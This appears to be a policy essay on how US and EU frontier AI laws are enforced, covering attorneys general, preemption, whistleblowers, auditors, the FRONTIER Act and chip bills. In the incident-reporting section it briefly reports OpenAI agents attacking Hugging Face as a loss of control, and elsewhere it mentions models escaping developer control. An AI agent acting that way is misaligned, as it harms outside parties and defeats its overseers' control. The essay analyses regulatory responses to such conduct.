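Few state offices employ anyone who could judge an evaluation of a frontier model. States can pool their efforts, as 46 did in the 1998 settlement that required tobacco companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. But states often hire private law firms for such cases in return for a share of the money, and that arrangement would be hard to use for a missing safety report, which causes no losses to recover. Voters elect most attorneys general, so a prosecution may also depend on whether the company is popular in the state. A state office without engineers can enforce a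 duty to publish a report by a set date, but a dispute about whether safeguards are adequate could occupy its whole technology staff for years.

The other obstacle is preemption. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot displace a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. That is difficult when Congress has passed no general AI statute. A state that needs the money or cannot afford the lawsuit may still back down.

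Congress could preempt state AI laws and still let states enforce the federal rules, though debates about preemption often treat these as a single choice. Under the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the federal government would take over the subject of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but state attorneys general "would retain authorities to enforce these standards", according to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call. Companies would have one set of duties, and states could enforce them even if the federal agency were unwilling to. Dodd-Frank went further by also letting states pass stricter consumer laws.

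OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would replace state laws and rely on federal evaluations. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluation methods do not exist yet, so Congress might preempt working state laws years before the federal replacement could function. Khan also warns that the proposal would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that would lead to years of litigation unless Congress defined it.

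A drafter could deal with the gap by making preemption depend on events that anyone can verify. State laws might lapse only when the federal testing regulations take effect, and revive automatically if the Secretary repeals or suspends those regulations. Like a hammer clause, this would give companies that want a single national law a reason to want the federal regulations.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a company skipped a test long before any outsider does. Whistleblower laws usually forbid the company from dismissing or punishing an employee who reports a problem. The main drafting question is which reports to protect. If the law protects only reports of violations, it leaves out dangers that no law yet forbids, which are common in a new field.

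For whistleblower protection, a standard is better than a rule. In LawAI's comments on the Draft Report, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold recommend protecting people who disclose risks to public safety even if the company has not broken the law or its own policies. They quote existing statutes that do this, including one for federal employees that covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They warn against protecting disclosures only when the company has violated its own policies, because companies could then reduce their exposure by writing weaker policies. An employee who reports in good faith should not lose their job because a judge later thinks the danger was too small.

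The law must be more precise about rewards, because someone has to calculate them. Under another part of Dodd-Frank, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. It has paid more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed in 2025, would create a similar programme for chip smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. A range that wide suggests the Commerce Department does not know where the chips are, which is a reason to pay informants. If the 10 to 30 per cent scale had applied to the $252 million that Applied Materials paid in February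 2026, an informant could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Rewards suit chip rules because a shipment either had a licence or did not, and a warehouse worker or freight clerk can often tell.

Rewards of this kind depend on the agency acting, however. If Commerce collects no fine, the informant gets no reward and has probably ended a career by coming forward. A legislature worried about inaction should let informants take the same evidence to a state attorney general, or sue for the penalty themselves as relators do. This is harder in chip cases, because the evidence may be secret and the states have no general role in export controls. Congress may have to accept that rewards for reporting smuggling will help only if the agency is willing to enforce the law.

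### Auditors and independent verification organisations

An outside auditor can inspect a company without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Several proposals would license private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess developers' safety measures. Some would reward a developer that passes, for example with a partial defence in a later negligence suit.

An auditor can verify that a developer ran the tests it described, kept accurate records, restricted access to the model's weights and counted its training compute properly, but cannot currently certify that the model will not contribute to a disaster. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring two of the most important risks in OpenAI's proposal, loss of human control and AI systems that improve themselves. The proposed annual audit would test whether a company followed its own safety framework,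 so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit would not check whether the published report was complete or whether the company had withheld too much as a trade secret.

Auditors need precise criteria because they compare facts with a requirement. If the requirement is "adequate safeguards", the auditor can only offer an opinion, and a developer can look for a firm with a more favorable one. Precise criteria are not sufficient, though. Lehman Brothers' auditor approved its accounts while the bank was using Repo 105 transactions to look safer than it was.

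The harder problem is that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, but companies still pay for the audits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about how much this matters. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors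 for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The reformed auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Those measurements also required an instrument that gives the same result no matter who uses it, and AI safety mostly lacks such instruments. Still, the main reforms suit a statute written out of distrust of officials unusually well. Congress could require developers to pay into a fund and have a lottery choose the auditor from a list. Officials would then have little to decide except who belongs on the list.

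The AI market makes the conflict of interest worse. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its revenue if one leaves. If several IVOs compete for those clients and certification helps in court, the most lenient IVO has an advantage that only a regulator willing to revoke licences can remove. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That is probably right if the government is willing to enforce the law, but an unwilling government would find it harder to silence a private auditor who must send each report to every state attorney general as well as the federal agency.

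### Too many enforcers

One objection to letting fifty attorneys general and any number of private plaintiffs enforce a law is that they will interpret it differently. A court in California might hold that "reasonable care" requires a particular test while one in Texas holds that it doesn't, and a developer cannot easily release different models in each state. A single agency would at least give one answer. This is a strong argument against letting states and private plaintiffs enforce a vague duty, but a weak one against letting them enforce a deadline, because courts would have little to disagree about.

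Precise duties can cause a different problem, because when breaches are easy to prove, a badly designed penalty can quickly lead to excessive liability. The Illinois fingerprint law sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. A manager at the restaurant chain White Castle sued because employees had to scan their fingerprints to see their pay records. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

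Private enforcers also change an agency's priorities, though not necessarily for the worse. Between 2005 and 2015, plaintiffs filed 141 suits over missed deadlines for deciding whether to protect endangered species, and GAO found that the Fish and Wildlife Service had to postpone other duties as a result. But Adelman and Reilly-Diakun describe a study by Eric Biber and Berry Brosi that found the species in these suits were, by the agency's own measure, under greater threat on average than those the agency had chosen itself.

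A legislature can limit these costs without giving the federal executive a veto. It can require notice, give companies a short time to correct a late report, cap the total penalty for each missed report, and let the first suit block later ones. The statute should let a government case block a private suit only if the government seeks at least the fixed penalty. In Texas in 2025, Earthjustice gave notice that it would sue a plastics manufacturer over pollution, and the state filed its own case before the group could. The notice period may have worked there as Congress intended, but a government friendly to the company could use the same step to file a mild case and settle it cheaply.

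None of these limits makes private plaintiffs well suited to enforcing duties that require judgement, such as maintaining adequate safeguards. Congress could leave enforcement of those duties to the federal agency and the state attorneys general, who have some reason to care about the company's side, and let private plaintiffs sue only over missing reports, skipped audits and late disclosures.

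## How current AI laws and bills combine rules and standards

No American frontier AI law now requires a court to decide whether a developer was careful enough. The state laws apply once training exceeds a fixed number of operations, require the developer to write its own safety policy, and penalise it for breaking that policy or misleading the public about it. The EU has instead given developers broad duties and left a regulator to interpret them. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, mostly follows the state laws.

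| Text | Trigger | Duty | Proof | Sanction and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Report on each new frontier model; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation; state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same | Largely the same | Similar reports; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations; state attorney general |
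| Illinois's SB 315 | Largely the same | Largely the same | Similar reports, plus third-party audits | Civil penalties; state attorney general |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Evaluations, documentation and reports of serious incidents | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; European Commission |
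| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Model reports, annual audit, licensed assessor for the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day; US Attorney General and some states |

California and New York both tried a standard first. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against mass harm, and the New York bill of June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with something close to California's later law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed the same model, but its law is the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Unpacking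 the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report because it counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, although the bill never defines the phrase. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add requirements on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

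The EU's duties are the vaguest in the table, because a developer must mitigate "systemic risks" and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

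The EU's vague duties also carry larger penalties. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, or 3 per cent of its revenue, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. These are all maximums, so a court or regulator could set a trivial fine.

### When a company's own policy becomes law

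SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address, such as how the developer assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and leaves the content, including the choice of safety tests, to the developer. After publishing the framework, the developer must comply with it. This turns a vague statutory duty into more specific private rules, which the developer can update without waiting for the legislature.

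The drawback is that the law punishes developers for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. Suppose one developer promises to run five named tests and spend two weeks trying to make a model misbehave, while another promises "appropriate testing". If the first developer runs only four of the tests, it has broken the law. The second can run one test and claim to have complied. Lawyers will therefore advise the first developer to make its promises vague too.

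An accusation against OpenAI shows how disputes over frameworks are likely to go. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

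A negligence court would have asked whether it was careless to release the model without the safeguards. Under SB 53 the question is what OpenAI's sentence meant, so OpenAI could benefit from an ambiguity it had created. Courts have long read ambiguous contract terms against whoever wrote them. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks in one line.

Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that makes a significant change must publish a justification within 30 days. It could weaken its framework, release a model the next day, and justify the change four weeks later. Requiring the justification 30 days before the change would at least give outsiders time to object.

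In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that companies have broken the public's trust and that under voluntary transparency they decide how much to disclose. The coalition is right that a framework a company writes for itself is a weak constraint if the company is careless. But a legislature that doubts the regulator will act may still prefer such frameworks, because outsiders can compare a published framework with what the company did, and a company can't avoid its obligations by waiting for a regulator to write them.

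The FRONTIER Act tries to combine rules and standards. Large developers must write frameworks on nine subjects, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set minimum requirements for them. If the Under Secretary never sets those requirements, the frameworks only have to describe how the developer handles each subject, even if it handles them badly.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and "acceptable levels"

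The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below. The two upper tiers use figures for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also follow a published framework, hire an auditor every year, and register |
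| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessments |

The bill ties its upper tiers to research spending, an approach that a supporter quoted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praises for sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. A company of any size that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish reports and disclose incidents.

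The annual auditor checks whether a developer substantially followed its own framework. IVOs have the harder job of judging whether the framework and everything around it achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the text introduced in the U.S. House, this means mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

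This is a standard, and an unusual one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's anticipated benefits are worth $200 billion, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. The expected loss is

0.1 × $1,000 billion = $100 billion,

so the model passes. Now suppose that a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the chance of disaster, which would save $50 billion on average. Ordinary negligence law would generally require the safeguard, because it costs far less than the harm it prevents. The bill's test would not, because the benefits already exceed the risk without it. The more useful the model, the more avoidable danger the test accepts. If the benefits were worth only $80 billion, though, the model would fail even if the developer had taken every known precaution.

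Congress could easily make the test require cost-effective safeguards as well, by adding that the developer must take every precaution that costs less than the risk it removes. But no IVO can measure the chance of a disaster, so in practice the licensed IVOs and the Under Secretary will decide what counts as "acceptable".

A developer does not break the law just by falling short of this standard. The bill penalizes very large developers for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, or not responding to its findings. A developer that receives a bad assessment has 14 days to describe the corrective action it has taken or "intends to take". The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on that response, and the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections, but the bill does not specify which.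 The strict deadlines therefore cover responding to and reporting on an assessment that is not binding by itself, unless it leads to an emergency order.

The bill puts more pressure on the IVOs. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that was ignored. This gives it a reason to record the problems it finds. But the bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they assessed. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a merely careless IVO would risk only losing its licence, and only if an official were willing to revoke it.

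### Three 180-day deadlines

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue regulations on the minimum content of frameworks, the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Each regulation requires public notice and comment. Judging by the record of similar deadlines in environmental statutes, the Under Secretary will probably miss the deadline for all three.

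None of the deadlines has a hammer clause, and the one for IVOs has almost the opposite effect. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. If the Under Secretary licenses nobody, the developer never has to hire one. Delay would therefore benefit the companies with the most to lose from strict assessments.

Even an Under Secretary who wants to license IVOs might be unable to. To license one, the official must find that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of mitigation, and nobody currently knows how to ensure that. An honest official could refuse every application for years, and the programme could stall as EPA's air toxics programme did before 1990. Congress could avoid this by requiring only that the plan use the best available methods.

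The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority in its summary as narrow, but much of the bill depends on it:

| Provision | If the Commerce Department does nothing |
|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Applies at once |
| Framework and annual audit for large developers | Apply one year after enactment |
| Incident reports to the government | Developers have no official channel for sending them |
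| Registration of large developers | Developers have no form to file |
| Assessment by an IVO | Never begins |
| Enforcement by states | Uncertain |
| Preemption of state laws | Applies at once |

The registration clause bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a statement in the form that the Under Secretary prescribes. Read literally, they would all be breaking the law if the Under Secretary prescribed no form. A court would probably excuse them, and the penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, would hardly affect a company that spends billions.

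The last row is more serious because state laws would lose force on the day of enactment, while large developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor. During that year, nobody could require an audit. The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that obligations already in force are not new. The sponsors plainly intend the clause to cover existing obligations too, so the question would probably go to court.

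The bill as introduced also does not protect whistleblowers. The June draft would have protected people who reported violations of federal AI law, but not people who reported dangers that no law yet prohibited. California's protections might survive preemption because they regulate how employers treat their staff rather than what developers must disclose.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model, including a company's internal use of it, on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can cover particular users or uses instead of the whole model. The process begins with a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close. If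 the developer waits until the last permitted day to ask for a hearing, the timetable runs as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
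| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

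At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, so a developer could lose a model for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. After that, the federal trial court in Washington can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that favours the government.

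The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years presents a risk today. A judge would probably expect more urgency, but the drafters could settle this by requiring the harm, rather than the risk, to be imminent.

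The time limits also do not constrain a Secretary who prefers not to act. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary "may" issue an order and need not reply. Under *Heckler*, a court would be unlikely to review the refusal. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral within a few days and send the reasons to Congress would take very little effort and put any refusal on record.

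Officials might also get around the bill's ban on using other powers against an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, Commerce could describe an order like its June 2026 letter to Anthropic as ordinary protection of technology under export law. The bill lets a developer sue over a restriction that evades the emergency procedure, so a judge would at least examine the government's real reason.

### Rival federal proposals

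H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. Other proposals have since appeared, and they differ on whom to distrust.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and provide for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Maloy adds that outsiders would check the companies' work. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could pass stricter laws. Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the text, so it is too early to judge how precise its duties will be.

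Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would make it harder to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach the level of harm set in California's law, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but not need a licence, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result.

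Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption clause, which it conceded was not precise enough.

The two procedures differ mainly in whether the model is available during the first few weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act it stays off while the government assembles its case, and under Anthropic's draft it stays available until a judge agrees to block it. Courts can act within a day or two in an emergency, so the delay in blocking a model may be shorter than the critics fear if the government already has evidence. Requiring the government to go to court first better protects a company from an administration that wants to punish it. The choice of procedure makes no difference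 if the administration does not want to act.

Senate negotiators have gone back to a standard. In September, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would create a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe releases, and developers could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state laws. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and no text was public.

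A duty of care would let the government act against a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework. But it would be the hardest duty in these proposals to enforce without a willing agency.

### Chip bills

The choice between rules and standards is simpler in chip legislation, because engineers can measure a chip's performance and, to some extent, its location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members proposed in 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location.

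One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

10 × 300 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres

from the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip meant for Malaysia is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary networks add delay, and a smuggler who extracted the secret key could fake the reply. Even so, this is much better proof than anything available for the safety of a model. The bill leaves the technique to Commerce, so the statute would not become obsolete when engineers found a better one.

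The bill uses Commerce's export classifications to define the chips it covers. That keeps the definition current without a new law, but it lets Commerce shrink the bill's coverage by changing the classifications. Other bills put limits in the statute. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer scarce chips to American buyers first, included performance figures in its definition. The SAFE CHIPS Act, proposed in December 2025, would require Commerce to deny licences for 30 months for any chip sold to China that was more powerful than those it already allowed. That duty is precise, and its short term limits the damage if the figures become outdated. But a statutory definition that counted only processing performance would have the same gap that let Nvidia sell the H20.

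The AI OVERWATCH Act takes a third approach. It would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of proposed sales to countries of concern and give Congress 30 days to block them, as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Blocking a sale would still require passing a law, which the President could veto, so the bill would do more to publicize sales than to control them.

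Sponsors have tried to attach chip limits to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators removed it from the final law in December 2025. Supporters could try again with the next defence bill, S. 4784, to which senators were already submitting amendments in June 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

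Commerce would administer nearly all of these provisions, and nothing in the Chip Security Act would take effect automatically if Commerce missed the 180-day deadline. Congress could add a hammer clause banning exports of covered chips after a set date unless the chips could verify their location.

### Two cases while the Commerce Department does nothing

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been law for two years and the Commerce Department has issued no regulations, licensed no IVO and answered no letters. One company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Another, which has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, skips its annual audit. The second company has $1 billion in annual revenue and has spent $6 billion on AI development over three years, so it is a large developer but not a very large one. Each row of the table covers one law or bill on its own, without preemption.

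| Law or bill | Model at 6 × 10^25 | Skipped audit at 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | No violation, unless the company's framework promised an audit |
| RAISE Act | Not covered | Much the same, from January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Not covered | Violation once the audit duty applies; Illinois can sue |
| EU AI Act | Covered if sold in the EU | No annual audit as such, but the Commission can test the model itself |
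| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Violation; the Justice Department can sue, and perhaps the states |

Commerce's inactivity hardly matters for the smaller model in most rows, because the trigger already excludes the model. The exception is the EU, where the company would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, whatever happened in Washington. Anthropic's draft, with its 10^25 threshold, would also cover the model, but only Commerce could ask a court to block the model. The bill under discussion in the Senate would apply to models with the "most advanced capabilities", which could include an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But if Commerce had to decide which models qualified, none would qualify while it was inactive.

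The skipped audit is a better test of the FRONTIER Act's drafting. The audit duty begins on a fixed date, and Commerce has no part in it. Anyone can see whether the company published a summary and a redacted report, which are due 30 days after it receives the audit. After one year the maximum penalty is $365 million, about 18 per cent of the company's average annual spending on AI development. The Justice Department can sue without hearing from Commerce.

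If the Justice Department is also unwilling to act, enforcement falls to the states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) supported state enforcement in the June draft because, with several enforcers, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". But under the July bill, a state attorney general can sue only after opting in to receive reports "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, which the Under Secretary "may" issue and in this case has not. Illinois could argue that the right to opt in comes from the statute, and that the regulations would only have set the procedure. That is the more sensible reading, but the company would contest it, possibly for years. Congress could remove the problem by letting a state opt in with a letter.

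If Illinois wins that point, it still has to notify the US Attorney General, who can file a separate federal case. The state's case then stops, and it resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding resolution on the merits. A Justice Department reluctant to enforce the law could therefore sue for the missing audit, settle for $100,000, and probably end the matter for every state.

Illinois could have sued under its own law if the FRONTIER Act had not displaced it. The SAFE AI Act would apparently preserve that option, since states could keep stricter laws. Anthropic's draft would displace state laws on third-party evaluation, but its evaluators certify themselves, so they could start work even if the department were inactive. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs cannot start until Commerce licenses them. Licensing keeps out bad evaluators if the official is diligent, but it also keeps out good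 ones if the official does nothing. A statute could address both cases by letting an evaluator that meets listed qualifications begin work 90 days after applying, unless the Under Secretary has refused the application and given reasons.
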